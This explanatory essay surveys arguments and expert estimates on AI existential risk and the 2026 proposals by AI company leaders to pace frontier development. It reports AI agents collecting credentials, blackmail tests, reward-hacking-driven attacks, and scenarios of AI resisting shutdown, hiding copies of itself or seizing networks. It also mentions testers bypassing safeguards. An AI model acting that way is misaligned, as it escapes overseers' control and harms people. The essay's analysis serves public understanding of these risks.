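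AI progress comes from more training compute and from better methods, which get more out of the same compute. If each used to supply half the progress, and total progress doubles while compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast. If methods used to supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

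Better methods come from researchers' labor and from experiments, which also need compute. Cotra treats the two as equally important:

research output = √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same compute for experiments, tripling output takes nine times the labor, and doubling it takes four times. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas first, so Cotra thinks the current figure may be around ten, as if every researcher did ten days of work each day. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

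The two figures are surprisingly close, but both are uncertain. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, partly for its small sample and its framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

Cotra's square root also matters a great deal because it assumes that extra labor can always make up for missing experiments. In the weak-link model of software releases, by contrast, even unlimited code raised releases by only 26%. If AI research worked the same way, no amount of AI labor could double its output. METR's finding is therefore some evidence that research is less constrained than software releases, if AI caused the speed-up.

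The second claim holds only if the speed-up compounds, with better AI doing more research and so producing still better AI sooner. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But under her formula, each further doubling of research output takes four times as much labor, so progress keeps accelerating only if each generation of AI adds research labor faster than the remaining problems get harder. METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

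Another objection, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has raised for more than a year, is that models lack basic abilities to learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he maintains that this makes them less productive, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030. METR's finding is strong evidence that progress has sped up, but much weaker evidence that it will keep speeding up.

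### Goals nobody intended

The third claim starts from how hard it is for people to say exactly what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat because his food turned to gold too. The fourth adds *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. A system with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of winning at chess would both benefit from staying switched on and having more computers, so either might resist attempts to shut it down.

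Both claims were mostly theoretical until recently, but the blackmail tests and the credentials that OpenAI's agents collected in July 2026 now provide some evidence for them. But the agents were trying to score well on a test, and they stopped when OpenAI ended the runs.

Amodei objects that the theory assumes a machine obsessed with a single goal, whereas real models have a jumble of humanlike motives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned of extinction for longer than almost anyone, replies that the number of goals makes no difference, because a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would still want resources for all of them. This reply works if the system pursues its goals relentlessly, but it doesn't show that training produces such systems, and Amodei argues that current models don't look like them.

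Most current models seem fairly nice most of the time, but experts disagree about how well this predicts how later ones will behave. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, expects that fixing reward hacking and grading models' work better will help for the next few generations. But in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he puts the chance that any one of today's methods would keep a superintelligence under control at 50% or less. The hope is that AI systems will find a better method while improving themselves, which requires people to trust the systems with the problem before knowing how to make them trustworthy.

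### Chances to intervene

Many people's first response to these scenarios is that somebody would notice. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and said they would then turn the computers off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" is "don't build one."

Blake Richards and other AI researchers developed the objection further in 2023. They argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centers, and so would have good reason to keep them alive. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which is a long way off. It could kill large numbers of people only with access to suitable weapons or infrastructure. Governments and companies could decide not to automate the economy fully or to give AI that access.

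Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after someone builds a superintelligence would be of little use. The superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into networks through unknown flaws and hide copies of itself. It could also embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that switching it off would do enormous damage.

This reply depends heavily on defining the system as better than people at everything, including preventing itself from being switched off. A system that was only somewhat better than people might try to escape and fail, giving everyone a warning. In the July incident, for example, OpenAI's agents caused problems and people shut them down. The incident also suggests that people may not recognize warning signs in time, because OpenAI staff had seen some of them in May.

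Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence more promising. It works only if people can tell when they have reached it and agree to stop. Anthropic has already tested the first condition. Its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as before and AI is plausibly the reason. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a confidential version, the company gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher.

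METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought the company had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. In November, Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. People with unusually good access to the data could not agree on whether the company had crossed its own threshold. A government would have a much harder time enforcing such a threshold on an uncooperative company.

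There will be many chances to intervene, as this objection holds, and that seriously weakens any scenario in which a harmless chatbot becomes all-powerful overnight. But the objection is weaker where it relies on people recognizing those chances and using them while their rivals are still going ahead.

### Biological weapons

Someone could misuse AI to create a catastrophic disease even if the model were neither superintelligent nor misaligned. This would require a person who wants to kill on a huge scale, an AI system that supplies the expertise they lack, safeguards that fail, and success in the laboratory. The catastrophe would be existential only if humanity never recovered from the damage.

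People who want to cause mass deaths are rare, and they have usually lacked the skill to do it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed. The fear is that AI could give such people the skill they lack.

Trial results differ greatly depending on whether participants have to plan a task or carry it out. In 2025 Anthropic gave participants two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it.

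The advantage nearly disappeared in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran an eight-week randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that require practical laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the novices with AI completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Overall, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the data were consistent with anything from a small decrease to an increase by a factor of 2.6.

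This is the best published evidence against the biological route, but it comes from mid-2025 models, and much stronger ones have come out since. The study also measured what ordinary novices do, while the worry is about the rare person with some training and a lot of patience.

Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help with such weapons. OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT's agent two months later. Both companies use filters that block answers about dangerous biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes how its testers got around the safeguards of every system they tried. But this took an expert about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to get around would stop most amateurs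 but few determined professionals. The filters also don't cover models that people can download and run themselves.

Defenses outside the models may matter more. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the institute published the study. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the experts' estimate fell back to 0.4%.

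An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is a catastrophe, but not close to an existential one. Covid-19 killed at least seven million, and humanity recovered. To be existential, a disease would have to reach isolated populations and defeat every attempt at quarantine and treatment, or cause a collapse that survivors could not reverse. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in 30 for engineered pandemics, with or without AI, and at one in ten for misaligned AI. Misuse is easier to imagine than loss of control and is probably more likely to kill millions. Loss of control is more plausibly existential, because an AI, unlike a disease, could adapt its plans when people resist it.

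### What the surveys asked

The largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), took place in October 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The survey asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to Bostrom's definition and wider than extinction alone.

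The Forecasting Research Institute had run a tournament a year earlier, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The participants were 80 experts, some of them AI specialists, and 89 superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events. Unlike survey respondents, they debated one another for months.

| Who answered | Outcome | Time span | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
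| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, caused by AI | No limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, caused by people's inability to control AI | No limit | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, caused by AI | 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |

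The first two rows can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be likelier than all of them together. Different random groups of researchers answered the two questions, and the more vivid wording produced the higher figure. For the 100-year question, a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 14.4%, above the median.

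Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The researchers gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same odds for machines being able to fully automate every *occupation* only by 2116. About 15% of the people invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. They all answered before AI agents could do a day's work alone, so the survey is now mainly a historical record, though it does show that many ordinary researchers took the risk seriously before 2026.

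Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, covered 111 AI experts. (*P(doom)* is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) In the survey, 78% agreed that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Many of the experts who give such estimates have evidently not studied the argument for the risk they are estimating, which is a reason to give their average less weight, whether one expects it to be too high or too low.

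### Ten percent in ten years

The most widely reported estimate of 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. On 8 September, after a colleague resigned, he wrote on X that there was a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade (Slashdot, *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'*, 2026). He thought the risk from current models was low. His estimate applies to a future without proper safeguards, but headlines such as *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) leave out that condition.

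It helps to convert such a figure to a yearly rate. If the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, call it r, then the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − r)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives:

r = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

At a constant rate, Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1.05% a year, and the researchers' 5% over 100 years is about 0.05% a year. Hubinger's yearly rate is therefore about twenty times theirs, although the total is only twice as high. The constant rate is a simplification, since anyone who thinks current models are fairly safe and later ones may not be must expect the risk to rise.

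Two other prominent estimates from that autumn concern the first two claims in the chain, not extinction. In a debate published on 27 November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but the two men agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that society needed a plan in either case.

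Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That estimate does not cover whether the system would do so. He also put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

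A person's P(doom) can depend heavily on which outcome counts as doom. In 2023, Christiano put the chance that most people would die within ten years of building powerful AI at about 20%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in that time at nearly 50%.

### Why experts disagree

Estimates from well-known people range from below 0.01% (LeCun) to above 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Fairly ordinary disagreements can produce a gap this wide when they add up across a long chain of claims, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that one side is foolish or doesn't care whether humanity survives.

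In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step in one such chain happening by 2070. He gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build AI that can plan and act strategically, an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build it, and a 40% chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use. He then gave a 65% chance that some of these systems would seek power in damaging ways, a 40% chance that this would grow until humanity was disempowered, and a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. Each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened, and multiplying them gives about 5%. Changing both 40% figures to 80% would raise the result to about 20%. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%.

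In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined which steps people dispute in arguments about AI. They used a group of language models to extract arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast and sort the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. When they paired arguments from opposite sides, the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs about existential risk and 37% of those about jobs.

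The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. They disagreed about existential risk mainly because their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect differed. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they differ on how fast it will improve and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects defenses to keep up with attacks, for example through personal AI assistants that block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century, with no second chance.

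Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the language models had to infer at least one premise in about three quarters of the arguments. But Field's survey had a similar result, with experts falling roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Altman drew the same distinction for the Senate in 2023, when he called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature".

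Discussion alone does not seem to settle disagreements about AI risk. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics study each other's arguments for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The groups were much closer on the chance of extremely bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the skeptics at 30%, so much of their disagreement was about when AI would be dangerous rather than whether it would be.

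### No track record

People trust weather forecasters because it rains on about 70% of the days when they say there is a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can check estimates of the chance of human extinction this way, because humanity has never gone extinct and nobody would be left to check them if it did.

Shorter-term predictions can be checked, and recent ones have mostly underestimated what AI can do. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard by 2025. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, a model had already reached that success rate on tasks that take a person roughly 12 hours, and Cotra called the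 forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

These misses are a reason to take the first two claims in the chain more seriously, but they provide little evidence about whether a superintelligence would turn on people or whether people could stop it. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored its tournament's early questions in 2025, it found no meaningful link between forecasters' accuracy on those questions and how much long-term risk they expected.

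Waiting won't do much to show which forecasts are right either. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 0.4%. If humanity is still here in 2036, the first expert will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.6%. The ratio of those probabilities is about 1.1, so surviving the ten years would favor the second expert's forecast only very slightly.

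## AI company leaders call for slower progress, June to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, some of the people building AI decided they were going too fast, though nobody can check in advance whether a forecast of human extinction is right.

### Airplanes now, nuclear material later

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for a US regulator that could keep an unsafe AI model off the market. He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. His example was the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. Under his plan, qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain computing-power threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that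 could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model's release or reverse it.

In January he had wanted little more than laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. He still thought this had been the right policy for its time, because a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the risks that mattered. He wrote that Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary rules, and that a company that fixes its list of safety requirements in advance can end up spending 95% of its compliance effort on items that hardly matter. He now wanted binding rules, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

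In June, Amodei treated the AI then on sale as a dangerous product and existential risk as something to prepare for. He wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material, perhaps relatively soon, and would then be "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety". He wrote that this might call for tougher measures, but he did not want to get ahead of the evidence.

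Alex Amadori, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, objected that restricting the deployment of powerful AI is not enough and that governments need to restrict its development too. The Hugging Face incident a month later was a good example, because most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released, which a regulator with power only over releases could not have blocked.

### "Gambling with our lives"

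On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, and he accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". He mainly feared recursive self-improvement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction that there will soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.

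Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By then his post had more than 115 million views. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up that money is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, but it is not evidence that his forecast is right. The systems he described did not exist yet.

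Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger gave his 10% estimate the same day.

### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In January he had called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He did not include the resignation in the two reasons he gave for the change.

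The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping build the next generation of AI. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had about doubled, which supports his claim about the speed but is weaker evidence for his claim about the cause. He thought recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

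His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei asked what would happen if agents with similar misalignment had greater abilities. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that is controlled remotely and survives attempts to remove it.

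Amodei described the harm in this forecast as economic, potentially hundreds of billions of dollars, which is less than 1% of annual world output. In Bostrom's scheme, the disaster would be global and endurable. Amodei added that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. Only that addition makes his warning existential, and he gave no date or figure for it. The dollar estimate may also be too narrow, since hospitals cannot work normally without their computers, as Ireland's experience in 2021 showed.

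The forecast is easier to check than most because it has a deadline, between March and September 2027. But it concerns what agents will be able to do, so a lack of incidents by then would not refute it. Tests like AISI's simulated networks would be a better guide. By December GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest of those, though it covers one company's network, far less than the whole internet.

### What to do with the extra time

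Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Slowing down to study their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment.

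Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident support this argument, because researchers could not have learned the same things from GPT-4.

But the argument covers only technical research. The pause letter also called for new regulators and laws, which take years to set up however weak the models are, so 2023 would have been a good time to start talking to legislators. In June, Amodei himself made the point that government is slow, comparing it to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

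### The three steps

Amodei's plan for pacing has three parts, and he does not insist that they happen in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outsiders, such as METR's staff, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
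3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step makes the second credible, because a company has little reason to slow down if it cannot see whether its rivals are doing the same. The second may conflict with competition law, which exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back, so Amodei says some forms of coordination would need the government's support.

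Anthropic committed itself only to the first of the three steps, the only one it could take alone. It had already argued against pausing by itself, saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted second-hand in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, was unsure that the three steps would deal with the danger Amodei described.

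About 1,337 AI company employees had already asked for something similar in a statement, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described in his newsletter. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief executive of the start-up Safe Superintelligence and senior scientists at Google and OpenAI.

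### Two rivals agree and the president does not

Altman replied within hours. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He also promised to match Anthropic's offer to evaluators. Musk, whose company SpaceX now builds AI models too, wrote, "Dario is right." By that afternoon, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) had reported that three chief executives were publicly calling for a slowdown.

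The leaders had not all agreed to the same thing, since Altman made one specific promise and Musk made none. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* attributes the warning about agents seizing the internet to "AI leaders", but neither Altman nor Musk mentioned it in his reply. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter a few months before launching his own AI company.

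Donald Trump was the most powerful opponent of slower progress. Grech (2026) reports in *Dario Is Right* that the president, on a visit to Ireland, rejected pacing as a gift to China. On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Three days later, Grech noted that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just endorsed.

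Trump's government was more cooperative than his posts suggested. That same month, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later praised. On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

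The first deadlines came later, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, had complained in January about talk of the end of the world, but he could agree to these measures without changing his mind because none of them limits how fast anyone may improve a model.

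The accord's name adds to the confusion over terms because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explained in *What's In A Name?* An executive order signed on the same day told federal agencies to use the term, though the legal definition stayed the same. In US government documents, Bostrom's word for a machine that might kill everyone can now refer to any AI, including programs that sort email.

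### Six weeks, fourteen days

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a US law. Companies would assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI, so that it stops short of full recursive self-improvement, and would set a pace for frontier development as a whole.

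He also described steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. It had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

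Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is a substantial sacrifice for one company, because if Anthropic has a three-month lead, it could lose half of it.

Anthropic's delay appears to offer everybody else very little protection. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, modeled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, whereas Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors keep training.

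The other new commitment concerns recursive self-improvement. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei presents this as an experiment and a small first step. The commitment partly addresses Amadori's objection to the June essay, since it restricts how a company uses a model internally.

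Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, thought the slowdown Dario Amodei offered was extremely small. In September he had compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. Häggström, who wants the driver to stop, corrected the second figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

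The arithmetic is on Häggström's side. Work does not cease during the 14 days, because the previous model can carry on with the research. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does. The old model then needs 14 days for work that the new one could do in 14/*s* days, so the wait costs:

delay = 14 × (1 − 1/*s*) days

If the new model doubles the speed of research, each wait delays progress by seven days. If it speeds up research by a quarter, the delay is less than three days. Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude to get from the take-off of self-improvement to a decisive level of capability. If each generation doubled the speed of research, the waits would add 42 days in total. The delay grows as self-improvement gets faster, but it can never exceed 14 days per model. The rule's main value may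 be that Anthropic's staff get two weeks to study each model before it starts to influence its successors.

### Is careful management enough?

Amodei also explains his main disagreement with people who want to stop in his second essay. He thinks it is a mistake to picture AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He writes of the risks that, with the right choices, "we can make them very small". This is a fair criticism of how people repeat figures like Hubinger's, which assumed that proper safeguards would be missing.

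In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this a theory of "operational excellence" and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he disagrees with Amodei about later ones. Good management can make an airline very safe because engineers already know how to build an airplane that stays in the air. Nobody has shown how to keep a superintelligence under control, and Christiano gives any one of today's methods at best a 50% chance of working. If he is right, a company could follow all its procedures and still fail.

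The disagreement extends to Anthropic's reason for existing. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that this approach works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one to adopt better practices and one to advance AI. He likes the recruiting trick but thinks the standards at "the top" are still woefully inadequate.

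Amodei rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on the company recognizing when this is the case, and in the autumn Anthropic and METR could not agree on whether the company had already crossed its own warning threshold for faster research.

### OpenAI's proposal and the trouble with perplexity

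Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own plan on the same day as Amodei's essay. They want AI labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

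Amodei's 14-day wait delays the use of each new model, while OpenAI's plan would set a level that no model may pass until its developer is ready. Companies can enforce such a level only if they can measure it. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as the shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

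Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one word at a time (strictly, one token at a time) and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. For a passage of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a passage has two words, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

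The measure is attractive because it gives one number for any language model and falls fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power, so a company could estimate before an expensive training run whether the model would break the limit. Most tests of dangerous abilities, by contrast, work only after the model exists.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. He was the lead author of the 2020 paper that established scaling laws using a closely related measure, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

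The last objection is the most worrying. Reinforcement learning can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company at the perplexity limit could keep improving its agents this way and stay within the rules. OpenAI found that such training had rewarded some of the cheating that led to the Hugging Face attack. A limit meant to make AI safer could lead companies to put more effort into the part of training where that problem arose.

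Kaplan's criticism does not rule out limits, and companies could combine perplexity with tests of hacking, biology and long tasks. But an agreement with more tests would leave more to argue about.

### Cures and growth in the same essay

Amodei also described AI's potential benefits when he called for a slowdown. Before the first warning in his September essay, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, greatly speed up economic growth and bring about a renaissance of democracy. He mentioned that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer. His November essay opened with his start as a biologist looking for treatments. In June he devoted a section to getting AI's benefits to people sooner, and worried that drug regulators would delay them.

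The employees who asked for pacing also began by describing a "dramatically better future". OpenAI's proposal combines the two views differently, with limits that evolve as safeguards are checked before each further improvement. Altman and Brockman can say superintelligence is worth giving up to keep human control while still running a company that builds ever more capable models.

Mowshowitz finds these openings the most frustrating part of Amodei's essays. But the promise does some work in the argument, because it sets the price of a delay. Suppose, very generously, that AI would soon save 40 million lives a year, and that slowing down by a year would put this off by a year. About 8.2 billion people are alive. Counting only them, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than:

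40 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.5 percentage points

Someone who shares Hubinger's 10% estimate of the risk should accept the extra year if they believe it would remove at least a twentieth of that risk, or half a percentage point. Someone who agrees with LeCun that the risk is below 0.01% should refuse, because the entire risk is smaller than half a percentage point. Bostrom also counts the future that extinction would destroy, so a much smaller reduction would justify the year for him.

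This calculation probably overstates the harm of a pause. New drugs typically spend seven or eight years going through regulators, as Amodei noted in June, so a pause in training would not delay every cure by the same amount. The faster approvals he wants could save patients far more time than a six-week delay would add to their wait.

### Who should set the pace?

The table lists the main commitments and proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

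| Measure | Companies | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic, OpenAI | Begun at Anthropic; promised by OpenAI in September |
| Delay in pretraining the next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, until January |
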